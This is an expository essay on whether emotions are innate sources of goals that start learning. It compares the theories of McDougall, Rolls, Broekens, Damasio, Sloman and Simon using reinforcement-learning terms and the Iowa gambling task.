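# Whether Emotions Are Innate Sources of Goals That Start Learning

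## The claim and the terms it uses

Some psychologists and neuroscientists hold that emotions are inborn mechanisms that determine what a young animal pursues and avoids before it knows anything about the world, and that it could not start learning without them. For example, a two-year-old girl who has never paid much attention to dogs meets one in a park. It barks, and she takes fright, cries and runs to her father. He picks her up, and after a minute she calms down. A week later she sees a different, quiet dog across the road and gets behind her father's legs, and from then on she avoids dogs.

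She learned part of this, but part was in place before she had learned anything about dogs. The psychologist William McDougall made this distinction in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908). He wrote that any sudden loud noise can excite fear in people and most animals, even if they have never been harmed by such noises. Whatever the animal sees along with the noise can then come to excite fear too. Birds on an uninhabited island ignore the first men to land there, but flee at the sight of a man once the men have started shooting. A child whom one man has terrified may later fear other men with a similar face or similar clothes, without recalling the first man. On this account, the girl was already disposed to fear loud noises when she came to the park, and she learned to fear dogs there.

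Her dash to her father is harder to classify as innate or learned. Perhaps small children have an inborn tendency to run to a caregiver when something alarms them. But for two years adults have also picked her up when she cried, and she learned to walk, and to tell her father from a stranger, well before she met the dog. Because she had already learned so much, her case can illustrate the terms of the debate but can't settle where her learning began.

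### Emotion, reflex and drive

As a working definition, an emotion is a state, such as fear, anger or affection, that is triggered by an event, feels or counts as good or bad, and changes what the animal does and learns. Theorists dispute the exact definition. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review that covered 92 definitions, along with nine statements from sceptics. Theorists agree more about what a typical episode contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists the parts, and the girl's fright has them all: she takes the dog to be dangerous, her heart speeds up, she feels awful, her face shows it, she wants to get away, and she can attend to nothing else. Theorists disagree about which of these is essential. One tradition picks the feeling, another the evaluation of the situation, and another the push to act.

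What an emotion does and whether anyone feels it are separate questions. In Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett's *What is An Emotion?* (2019), a dialogue between two neuroscientists who disagree about most of the subject, Ralph Adolphs treats an emotion as a functional state, which scientists identify by what it does, whatever it feels like and however the brain produces it. *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018) also sets conscious experience aside. This lets scientists study what emotions do without first answering the very hard question of what animals feel, and it doesn't deny that animals have feelings. The idea that emotions supply goals and start learning is about function, so if the girl's fear sent her to her father and changed how she treats dogs, it supplied a goal and started learning, however it felt to her.

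In that dialogue, Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that anyone can infer functions from behaviour so easily. One observer may infer fear from an animal's stillness while another infers confusion and vigilance, and Barrett sees no objective test of who is right. Adolphs replies that functions are products of evolution, so there is a fact about what they are. Barrett's objection still applies to any experiment in which researchers infer fear from an animal's movements alone.

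When the dog barked, the girl probably blinked and flinched before she did anything else. These were reflexes, movements that a stimulus triggers directly and in much the same form each time. Fear is less fixed. It may make her run, freeze or hide behind a bench, depending on what is nearby. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, places emotions between reflexes, which are too rigid for many of the threats an animal meets, and deliberate action, which is too slow. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, list seven features that help to tell an emotion from a reflex. The girl's fear could show all seven: it could outlast the bark, grow as the dog comes closer, carry over to similar dogs, engage her whole body, alert her father, be negative, and arise without her choosing it.

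A drive is a push to correct a bodily shortage or excess. If the girl had been hungry that afternoon, hunger would have pushed her towards food whether or not there was a dog in the park. Adolphs doesn't class hunger and thirst as emotions because they are not about anything in the surroundings. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*, however, describes a baby's hunger as an emotional state. Adolphs concedes that the disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how the theory is judged. If a newborn's first learning turned out to start from hunger, this would support the theory if hunger is an emotion and count against it if hunger is a drive. Keeping emotions and drives separate seems better because it makes the theory easier to refute.

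### Goals and rewards

A goal is a represented state of affairs that an agent selects actions to bring about or prevent. The girl's goal in the park was to be next to her father and out of the dog's reach. An observer could check this by blocking her path with a bench. If she goes round it, she is acting to reach a particular place, whereas a creature with only a fixed response would keep walking into it. McDougall relied on the same sign. Obstacles tend to intensify this kind of striving, which stops only when the creature reaches its end, exhausts itself, or gives way to a stronger tendency.

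A reward is a positive or negative signal that rates what has just happened, and learning uses it to make actions more or less likely. The girl's fright in the park produced a negative reward, and her father lifting her produced a positive one.

Many psychologists use the word "reward" differently. Rolls (2018), in *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, calls a reward anything for which an animal will work and a punisher anything that it will escape or avoid, and says that these are the goals of action. In his usage the father's arms are the reward, whereas computer scientists treat the arms as part of the world and call the score that the learner receives on reaching them the reward. Rolls's usage tends to hide two possibilities that the computer scientists' usage allows for. A score can make running more likely next time in a creature that represents no future state, and a creature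 could pursue a goal even if nothing scores its success. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, object on similar grounds that standard models of reward learning in the brain leave out the organism's goals, because they treat the organism as purely reactive, the sum of its past rewards and punishments.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from such scores. Barto describes it as a loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent receives some representation of the state of its surroundings and takes one of the available actions. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and is in a new state. Over many rounds the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. For the girl, the state was a barking dog in front of her and her father behind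 her, the action was to run, and the new state was safety in his arms. The reward on arrival was high, so she is now more likely to run to him in a similar situation.

Nobody has to tell the learner which action was correct. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab describe a robot that has to put away the objects in a room. Specifying the right movement at every moment would take a teacher who already knew how to do the task, but counting the objects put away is easy. The robot could also earn reward for keeping its battery from running flat, a signal that looks much like a drive.

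Rewards often come several steps after the action that earned them, so many of these agents also learn values, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation. When the quiet dog appeared across the road, the situation already had a low value for the girl, though nothing bad had happened yet. Agents commonly learn values by correcting them after each prediction error, which is the difference between the reward they expected and the sum of the reward they received and the further reward they now expect.

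Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, compares a negative value to fear and a positive one to hope. The word "fear" can mean either the fright that the bark caused or the expectation of trouble that the quiet dog caused a week later. The expectation is learned. Only the fright could have come before the learning, so a theory about how learning starts has to be about states like the fright.

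The loop works with any reward. If the signs were reversed, the girl would learn to seek out barking dogs. An engineer chooses a robot's reward, and Rolls proposes that natural selection determined the girl's. In his account, genes specify which stimuli an animal finds rewarding or punishing before any learning, and the animal then learns which actions secure or avoid them. Genes that specified the movements directly would produce only reflexes and other fixed patterns of action.

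### Innate signals and bootstrapping

A trait is innate when it is present because of the genes and ordinary development, without learning from relevant experience. It need not be present at birth, since people count the changes of puberty as innate although they come years later. A trait can also be universal without being innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) repeats the philosopher Stephen Stich's counterexample that everybody believes water quenches thirst, yet the belief hardly seems innate. If every child in the girl's town grew up wary of dogs, the wariness could be innate, or the children could have learned it because the town had many noisy dogs.

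The word "innate" is also ambiguous. The same entry cites a count of as many as 26 properties that people associate with innateness, and describes a long-standing worry that researchers find evidence for one property and infer another. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi offers a test that suits the girl's case. He calls a mental capacity innate when experience triggers it without containing enough information to teach it. By this test her fright looks innate, because nothing in the sound of a bark could teach her heart to race or teach her to run for cover. Her fear of dogs doesn't look innate, because she could only have learned what dogs look like by seeing one.

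Bootstrapping means using a simple inborn signal to start learning, which then supports more complex learning. For example, a dog's bark frightens a girl, and she comes to fear the sight of the dog as well. Later the word "dog" is enough to frighten her, and a warning about the neighbour's dog keeps her out of a garden where she has never seen one. Each step relies on the one before, and only the response to the noise had to be inborn. In Rolls's terms, pain, or the taste of food to a hungry animal, is a primary reinforcer, and a stimulus that gains its power by association with one is a secondary reinforcer. Rolls adds that a single experience can be enough to form the association. William James had a version of the idea in 1890, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "Most instincts are implanted for the sake of giving rise to habits". He thought that once the habit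 exists, the instinct has served its purpose and fades.

### Four claims

The view that emotions are innate sources of goals that start learning consists of four claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

The first is that emotions supply goals. McDougall held the strongest version of this view. He thought that each instinct has an emotion at its unchanging core, that instinctive impulses "determine the ends of all activities", and that pleasure and pain only guide the choice of means. But goals could also come before emotions. Baciadonna and colleagues define emotions as responses to events that bear on an individual's goals, needs and well-being. If that is right, the girl already had some stake in staying unhurt, and her fear was a reaction to a threat to it. Rolls is sympathetic to the general idea that emotions supply goals, but he too places the source before the emotion,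 in the rewards and punishers that genes specify, and treats the emotion as the state they elicit. The fear may still have created the particular goal of reaching her father, but it may not have created the concern that made this goal worth having.

Emotions could supply goals without being innate. If the girl had learned her fear from a mother who gasped at every dog, it would still have made her run. The dispute over innateness is more than a century old, according to *Beyond nature versus nurture*, and it continues. The Tomkins Institute's *Nine affects, present at birth, combine with life experience to form emotion* lists nine inborn affects, while Barrett holds that infants learn instances of fear, partly from their caregivers' words.

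A further claim is that early learning depends on emotions. An inborn fear could supply goals and still play no part in a child's first lessons, perhaps because it matures too late. McDougall thought that most human instincts are undeveloped in the first months of life, which fits poorly with his belief that an organism without instincts would lie inert and could never form a habit. "Depends" could also mean either that emotions help learning or that learning requires them. A child without fear might learn about dangerous dogs more slowly, after a few bites, or might never learn at all. Only the second outcome would show that this learning required fear, and it would be little evidence about how she learned to recognise faces.

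The last part of the claim is that emotions, rather than some other inborn mechanism, supply the goals that start learning. Other candidates include drives, curiosity and the tendency to predict what comes next. Whether this part holds depends heavily on how emotion is defined. Rolls counts almost any state elicited by a reward or punisher as an emotion, including the happiness produced by a pleasant touch. That definition is so broad that the claim can hardly be false. Adolphs doubts that even the brain's main reward circuit, which helps animals remember how to get food, is an emotion system, and would rather call it a broad system for motivation. On his narrower definition, the claim could more easily be false. Emotions and drives might also work together. The Tomkins Institute describes affects as amplifiers that can strengthen a drive. If hunger moves a baby to act only when distress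 amplifies it, what the baby learns depends on both.

### Why the answer matters

The claim matters for theories of mind because it concerns how much of a mind must be innate. If all four claims are true, a general-purpose learning rule and experience are not enough to produce anything like an animal mind, and psychologists need an inventory of the inborn emotions and what triggers each one. If drives or curiosity are enough to start learning, the inventory gets shorter, and emotions may be a product of learning. The philosopher Stephen Petersen ties emotion to learning even more closely in *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion*, where he proposes that emotions are the feedback mechanism that a creature has because its function is to learn.

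The question is practical for anyone who builds a reinforcement learning agent, because they have to decide what its reward will be. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to give machines something like emotion, finds that modern learning systems use emotion in two main ways, as a variable that shapes behaviour and as a goal that guides learning. Whether designers should copy animals' emotions depends on which of the four claims hold. If fear supplies goals that a reward signal cannot, an agent with only a reward signal lacks something the girl had. If her learning came from curiosity, or from predicting what the dog would do next, a designer who copied fear would have chosen the wrong part to copy.

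## Emotion as reward and as prediction of reward

Researchers have compared emotions to two kinds of signal in a reinforcement learning agent, its rewards and its predictions of reward (along with the errors in those predictions). People who make these comparisons often don't distinguish between the two, but only the reward is there from the start. The agent has to learn its predictions from the rewards it receives, so whether an emotion could start a child's learning depends on which signal it resembles.

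### States that rewards and punishers produce

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines an emotion as the state that a reward or punisher produces when it arrives, stops or fails to arrive. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he writes that praise produces happiness and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. If an expected reward doesn't come, the animal is frustrated or angry when it can do something about it, and sad when it can't. When a punisher stops, the animal feels relief. Each reward has its own set of these states, so going without ice cream feels different from going without a pleasant touch.

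Rolls estimates that there are about 100 primary reinforcers, such as pain and a sweet taste, which are rewarding or punishing the first time an animal encounters them. Different genes specify each one. He expects readers to add to his list and allows that some items on it may be learned. Genes do not have to specify a reward for everything an animal needs. An animal that lacks a particular vitamin may not at first choose the food that contains it. Some time after it eats that food, its bodily state improves. It associates the improvement with the taste and chooses that food from then on.

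Rolls uses two tests to find out whether an animal is pursuing a reward as a goal. In the first, the experimenter checks whether the animal will do something arbitrary to get the reward. If a rat can learn either to raise its tail or to lower it for a piece of food, no fixed link between food and movement can explain what it does. In the second, the experimenter lets the animal eat its fill and then offers it the chance to work for more of the same food. An animal that was pursuing the food as a goal stops at once, but one that has practised the action for long enough carries on, because the action has become a habit that the sight of the food sets off directly.

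Rolls adds that emotions are strong while an animal is still learning how to get something, and fade once the response becomes an automatic habit. This fits the idea that emotions belong to the early part of learning, but it applies to each new task at any age, not to infancy in particular.

Rolls's theory gives emotion a smaller part in supplying goals than it first appears to. He calls the state before the outcome motivation, and the state after it emotion. Suppose a person has an even chance of getting some fruit juice worth 1. While the person waits, the motivational state has a value of 0.5. Afterwards, the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice came and 0 if it didn't. The juice was already the goal before the emotion occurred. But Rolls also holds that an emotion can motivate, as when an animal that doesn't get an expected reward works harder to get it. The girl's fright in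 the park could do the same. The bark was the punisher, and the fright it produced made her want to be somewhere else.

The definition is broad but practical. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions, describes it as close to operational, because researchers can measure an emotion in any species by finding out what the animal will work to obtain or escape.

### Errors in the prediction of reward

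The computer scientist Joost Broekens starts from the predictions. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of prediction error. The standard formula is

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the situation the agent was in, and V(next) is the value of the situation it has moved to. The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes future reward count a little less than immediate reward. After each step, the agent adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to V(now).

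Suppose the dog in the park had bitten the girl. A bite scores −10, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. She knows nothing about dogs, so every situation starts with a value of 0.

| What happens | r | V(next) | V(now) | Error | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is near the dog and it bites | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | "near the dog" falls from 0 to −5 |
| At the next meeting she approaches it from across the road | 0 | −5 | 0 | −4.5 | "dog across the road" falls from 0 to −2.25 |
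| This time it doesn't bite | 0 | 0 | −5 | +5 | "near the dog" rises from −5 to −2.5 |

In the second row, approaching the dog produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, even though nothing painful has happened. She then assigns a lower value to seeing a dog across the road, although no dog has ever hurt her in that situation. With more meetings, the negative value could spread to earlier moments, such as reaching the park gate or walking to the park.

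The −10 for a bite is the only number about dogs in the table that had to be inborn. She also needed the learning rule and the ability to tell situations apart, but neither specifies what is bad. If a bite scored 0, every error would also be 0, and the values would never change, however often dogs bit her.

At the first bite the reward and the error are both −10 because she expected nothing, which may be why the two are so easily confused. They differ at the second bite. If she already expects −5 near the dog, another bite still has a reward of −10, but the error is only −5. If the dog bit her every time, the error would eventually shrink to zero, though the reward for each bite would still be −10. On Broekens's theory, her distress should fade while the pain stays the same.

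He can accept this because he doesn't count pain as an emotion. He treats pain, hunger, thirst and sweetness as hardwired signals whose meaning can't change, and he calls startle and rage "proto-emotions", hardwired responses that even flies and fish show. Joy and distress are positive and negative errors. Fear is an error that the agent only imagines, so it requires a model of what might happen next. In an example from his own family, his six-year-old son climbs rocks happily, while his wife is frightened when the boy merely looks into a ravine with her holding on to him. Although the climbing is more dangerous, the ravine frightens her because she can imagine the boy falling, which he can't yet do himself.

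On Rolls's theory, the girl's fright at the bark was an emotion if the noise was a punisher. On Broekens's, it was probably a startle, and her first real fear came a week later, when she saw the quiet dog and anticipated trouble. Broekens thinks babies show distress but no fear because they can't yet anticipate. His earlier paper cites developmental research in which fear, in the sense of worry, first appears at seven or eight months, well after distress. That order fits his theory, but it would also fit a theory that fear simply matures late.

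The rest of his case relies largely on similarities between joy and the prediction error. A joke gets less funny with each hearing, and the prediction error for a repeated event shrinks in a similar way. Both joy and the error depend on expectations, and both are linked to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In that earlier paper, Broekens asked whether such parallels show that joy *is* the error signal, and called the labelling a matter of debate. Even if he is right, emotion doesn't cause much. "It is not the fear that drives the behavior," he writes in the 2018 paper. The adjustment in value drives the behavior, and the fear is how that adjustment is expressed.

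### Sutskever on value functions

In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, what in machine learning corresponds to an emotion (*Ilya Sutskever*). "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever answered. A value function is the agent's whole set of learned predictions, the V in the formula. Sutskever added that he didn't think there was a great analogy, because value functions didn't play a very prominent role in how people were training models.

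A little later he suggested instead that emotions might adjust people's value function in a way "hardcoded by evolution", and that people may need this adjustment to act effectively. He also wasn't sure whether hunger counts as an emotion. Being a value function is different from adjusting one, and he didn't commit to either proposal. People learn a value function in the usual sense, so if emotions are one, evolution can't have written them in advance. But if emotions are inborn signals that adjust the value function from outside, they could exist before any learning and would act more like a reward. Patel was unsure about the same distinction later in the conversation, when he suggested that the brainstem directs the rest of the brain but said he didn't know whether to call this a value function or a reward function.

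Sutskever also thinks that an agent can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. In the usual way of training a model to solve problems, the model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function lets it learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If emotions were only a value function, a child without them would still learn, but slowly. She would still need the grade at the end, because without it there would be nothing for a value function to predict.

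Sutskever was puzzled by how evolution could give people inborn social desires. It is easy to see how it could make an animal want food that smells good, since a smell is a chemical and the genome can connect the sensor for it to the dopamine neurons. People also seem to have an inborn desire for good standing with others, but no sensor detects standing, so the brain has to infer it from a great deal of information. Sutskever considered the idea that evolution marks a fixed location in the brain and makes people care about whatever it represents. He rejected it because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. He called the origin of these desires a mystery. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that social emotions supply inborn goals, including Rolls, who lists acceptance within a group as a primary reward.

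### Damasio's patient

Sutskever's suggestion about evolution came from a case he remembered reading about. He said a man stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

He didn't name the patient. The closest match is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), though several details differ. Elliot had a brain tumour the size of a small orange, which pressed on his frontal lobes from below, and surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. The loss was mainly in the ventromedial (lower and inner) prefrontal cortex and was worse on the right. Afterwards his intelligence tested as superior, and he passed the tests that usually detect frontal damage. One involved noticing that the rule for sorting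 cards had changed, and another involved making sensible guesses about things like the number of giraffes in New York City.

At work, Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went bankrupt after putting his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* describes a patient known as EVR, whose history matches Elliot's, including the disreputable partner. EVR could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant, and the hours over socks may be a version of that detail.

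The biggest difference is in the emotions, which Damasio describes as reduced. Elliot told the story of his own ruin without any sign of distress, and he said that pictures of burning houses and injured people no longer stirred him as they once would have. Yet he was occasionally angry for a moment. He also started new businesses, collected junk, and dropped one task for another that he found more captivating. He evidently still had goals, but he had trouble ranking them and keeping to them. After a session in which he thought of plenty of good options for imaginary predicaments, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

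*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also raises the possibility that the damage impaired thinking as well as emotion. Damasio tried to rule this out. Elliot did at least as well as healthy people on memory, on predicting the consequences of social situations, and on moral reasoning. Damasio also found the same combination of flat emotion and poor decisions in all twelve patients he had studied with similar damage. But he left open that Elliot might have a subtle defect of working memory, the ability to hold something in mind while using it. He thought the loss of feeling might have caused even this, but the case can't show which came first, because removing a piece of cortex removes all of its functions at once.

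### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, "somatic" meaning bodily. When a person considers an option, the brain reproduces some of the feeling that followed similar options in the past, which marks the option as good or bad before the person deliberates at length. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) repeats Damasio's definition, in which learning connects these feelings to the predicted outcomes of certain scenarios. A negative marker warns the person against an option, and a positive one encourages them to choose it. A somatic marker is therefore a learned prediction, much like the −5 that the girl learns to attach to being near a dog.

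The group designed a card game to test patients like Elliot. A player starts with four decks of cards and a loan of $2,000 in play money, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, but some also carry penalties, which come to $1,250 in every ten cards. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card, with penalties of $250 in every ten. Ten cards from A or B, the bad decks, therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D, the good decks, win $250. The game stops after 100 cards, but the players don't know this in advance.

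In an experiment published in 1997, the group measured how much the players sweated, a sign of bodily arousal, and stopped the game now and then to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks, while they still couldn't explain which decks were bad. On average they had a hunch by about card 50 and a clear understanding by about card 80. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't sweat in anticipation and kept returning to the bad decks. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but still chose them.

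All the players, including the patients, had a skin response after they won or lost money, but the patients didn't react to the prospect of winning or losing. In the formula's terms, the patients seem to have kept something like r and lost the use of V. The comparison is loose, since money is itself a learned reward, but it suggests that the damage had spared the more basic signal.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that the healthy players had known more than Damasio's group assumed. According to *Emotion-based learning*, the 1997 questions were vague, asking players to tell the researchers all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland ran the game with two groups of 20 healthy people. One group got the old questions, and the other had to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay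 on average. The detailed questions revealed useful knowledge much earlier, and the players described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If they knew which decks were good, no unconscious feeling was necessary to explain their choices. The bad decks look better at first, and Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients have trouble reversing the preference they learn then.

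Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerned whether an emotional signal was present, and had never depended on the feelings being unconscious. They took patients who understood the game and still lost as evidence that knowledge wasn't enough. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who had the knowledge didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland couldn't answer that from their own data, because they had tested no patients and hadn't measured sweating.

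Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both knowledge and anticipatory skin responses in healthy players, questioning them after every ten cards. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before that point their skin responses didn't differ between good and bad decks. This counts against the claim that the feeling comes before the knowledge, but it doesn't explain the patients' failure.

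The game may also measure good judgement less well than either side supposed. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) recounted the choices in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*. Random choice would give 50 good-deck cards out of 100, and the healthy players averaged only 58.6 with the old questions and 63.55 with the new ones. With the old questions they took 27 cards from deck B and about 14 from deck A, though the two decks lose the same amount. Deck B has one huge penalty in every ten cards and deck A has five smaller ones, so the players seem to have chosen by how often they lost. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the data support neither hidden emotion nor explicit knowledge as a guide to far-sighted choices.

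Rolls rejects the somatic marker hypothesis for another reason. People with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps to produce bodily responses such as sweating, report nearly normal emotions, so he doubts that bodily responses are what matters. He looks instead to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area that Elliot lost. In monkeys it contains neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and people with damage there often keep making a choice after it stops being rewarded. On both accounts, the patients have trouble predicting rewards and correcting those predictions, and nobody in this dispute thinks that the patients stopped finding anything good or bad.

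### What adult patients can show about early learning

Elliot was in his thirties when Damasio met him. By then he had learned to talk, to work and to judge right from wrong, with his emotions intact for most of that time, and he kept what he had learned. Damasio writes in his introduction that a person's reasoning probably couldn't have developed without guidance from emotion and the body's other regulatory machinery, and that it probably can't work well afterwards without feeling. Elliot's case is evidence only for the second claim, because it shows what may happen when someone loses normal emotion after growing up.

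His case is indirect evidence about learning, because he failed to learn from his disasters. But he was an adult whose disasters involved investments and marriages, and a baby learning to reach for a cup may not need the same mechanisms.

People who suffered brain damage in infancy provide a better test, but such cases are rare. Neurologists have examined two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Like Elliot, they had normal basic abilities but took little account of the future consequences of their actions. Unlike him, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, which suggests that they had never properly learned the rules that he knew and ignored. This gives some support to the idea that learning how to behave among other people depends on the prefrontal cortex. However, there were only two patients, and their normal basic abilities count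 against the idea that *all* early learning depends on it. Neither had lost all emotion, either. To test whether a child needs inborn rewards to start learning, researchers would need to study one who felt no pain, pleasure in food or comfort in touch, and prefrontal damage doesn't remove all these feelings.

### Which reading makes emotion a source of goals

If an emotion is a reward, or the state that a reward directly produces, it can be a source of goals. The −10 for a bite exists before the girl knows what a dog is. By itself, it only makes her less likely to repeat what she did. It gives her a goal once she can represent being near the dog and choose among several ways of preventing that. Rolls's tests are meant to detect these abilities.

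If an emotion is a learned prediction or an error in one, it can pass a goal on but can't be its original source. The girl may come to avoid the road where the dog lives, which is a new goal that no gene specified, but she has it only because of the bite. In Broekens's theory, goals ultimately come from pain, hunger and other hardwired signals, none of which he counts as emotions. He and Rolls agree about most of the machinery, in which learned predictions build on inborn signals, but they apply the word "emotion" to different parts of it.

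An inborn prediction would complicate this. The formula allows a child to be born with a value of −5 for being near a snake. Moving towards one would then produce an error of −4.5 even if no snake had ever hurt her, and she would start to avoid places where she had seen snakes. At a learning rate of 0.5, each harmless encounter would halve the value, to −2.5 and then −1.25, unless she kept away from snakes and so never learned that they were harmless. Such a fear could supply a goal at birth, but only because it was inborn, not because it was a prediction. Engineers face a similar question when they add an emotion term to an artificial agent's reward, because a term computed from the agent's own predictions can't supply its initial goals.

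All of this assumes that a goal must have a reward somewhere behind it. The philosopher Aaron Sloman denies that.

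## Emotion as a source of goals that needs no reward

In the theories of Rolls and Broekens, an animal's goals follow from rewards. An engineer could also build an agent in which an inborn mechanism produces the goal directly, and no signal rates the result when the agent reaches it. Aaron Sloman calls such a mechanism a motive generator. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argues that animals and machines can have goals of this kind. He calls the motivation "architecture-based" because it comes from the way the agent is built.

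### Sloman's design

Sloman's example is a simple agent that perceives events and stores descriptions of them. A mechanism copies one of these descriptions into a list of desires. A planner then looks for actions that would make the event happen, and the agent tries them.

Suppose that, some weeks before the bark, the girl sees a boy throw a stick and a dog run after it. She stores the event, the mechanism copies it into her list, and now she wants a dog to run after a stick that she has thrown. She needs a stick, a dog and a way of throwing. The first stick is too heavy, and the second lands behind her. By the end of the afternoon she has learned more about sticks, throwing and dogs. Nobody praised her, and the design contains no signal that rates what happens as good or bad.

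She still needs feedback, because she has to notice that the stick landed behind her. But this feedback shows only whether she reached her goal, not whether the goal was worth pursuing. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky's definition of wanting fits this design and doesn't mention reward. According to Minsky (2005), in *Attachments and Goals*, you want a situation when some active process in your mind works to reduce the differences between that situation and your present one. For example, a hungry person with a can of soup lacks an opener, a bowl and a spoon, and each of these differences becomes a subgoal.

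The girl's knowledge of sticks may be useful to her years later. If such knowledge helped her ancestors, natural selection could have preserved the copying mechanism, even though copying gave them no reward at the time.

Sloman compares a motive generator to a reflex that triggers a goal instead of a movement. He thinks triggering a goal is better because the agent can reach it in whatever way the circumstances allow. If a loud noise made the girl run forwards, she would be safe only when her father happened to be in front of her, but if it makes her want to be next to him, she can go round a bench to reach him. The same inborn link could also serve her at every age. At six months she can only cry until he comes, but at two she can run to him, and at ten she can telephone him.

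A reflex that triggers a movement needs little more than a nerve and a muscle. One that triggers a goal is more flexible, but it is useless unless the animal can represent the goal and find a way to reach it. A newborn has little of either ability, so motive generators may not be able to start the very first learning.

The copying mechanism avoids a problem that puzzled Sutskever, who couldn't see how genes could specify a desire for something as abstract as good standing with others. Genes that build it don't have to describe any particular goal, because the child's perception supplies the description. But for the same reason, they can't ensure that she wants anything in particular. A generator that makes her want her father whenever she hears a loud noise has to identify him somehow, which raises Sutskever's problem again.

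### Motives without emotions

In the stick example, the girl wants something and tries to get it without being afraid, angry or affectionate. For Sloman, emotions come from interactions between motives. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) proposed that an emotion can arise when something fulfils or violates a motive, or triggers a motive generator, and this disturbs processes that other motives had started. Perhaps the girl was on her way to the swings when the dog barked. The bark triggered a new goal, which interrupted her plan and took all her attention. On this account, her fear was the disturbance, and the motive generator produced her goal of reaching her father.

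Sloman and Croucher argued in their 1981 paper that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt what it is doing, and that such mechanisms make emotional states possible. It doesn't follow that the robot needs the emotional states, just as a car needs an engine that makes noise but doesn't need the noise. Many readers took the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions, which Sloman (2004) calls a misreading in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*

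Sloman finds the same mistake in Damasio's reasoning, because the brain damage could have impaired a mechanism that both emotion and intelligence depend on. He also thinks that whether intelligence needs emotion depends on how emotion is defined. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is trivially true, since nobody can act without wanting something. If it means states in which one process disrupts another, the claim is false, and such states often interfere with sensible decisions. He objects to using the same word for a lasting preference for saving effort and for the fear of a stampeding herd.

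Sloman therefore agrees that inborn mechanisms can produce goals and that an animal can learn a great deal by pursuing them, but he doesn't think these mechanisms are emotions.

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, three researchers at IBM, disagreed with him about emotion. *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002) argued that a designer who wants a humanlike mind has to build emotion in as a working part. They thought emotion would help the system learn what things mean and acquire new goals, and would spare the designer from listing every trigger and response in advance. They cited experiments in which changing people's emotional state affected their memory, perception and attention. These experiments show that emotion influences learning, but not that learning requires it.

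Their view of where goals come from is closer to Sloman's than it seems. They describe emotion as a system that mobilises resources for "the goals specified by our motives", and their examples of motives include hunger, thirst and the desire for status. They add that emotion itself becomes a motive when people try to feel good and avoid feeling bad, but in that case the feeling works as a reward.

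### Emotion as an interrupt

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave emotion a more direct role in changing goals. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) starts from the observation that people can attend to only a few things at once, so they have to pursue most of their goals one after another. They normally move on to a new goal only when they reach the current one, get close enough to it, or run out of time or methods.

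Because some goals are urgent, Simon adds a process that keeps monitoring while the person is busy and can interrupt the current goal. Sudden intense stimuli, urgent bodily needs and alarming memories can all trigger it. A new set of goals then replaces the old one, and the body often becomes aroused. Simon identifies this interruption with much of what people call emotional behaviour, and he supposes that the feeling comes from the bodily arousal. He admits that the theory probably leaves out some of what people call emotion, such as being deeply moved by music.

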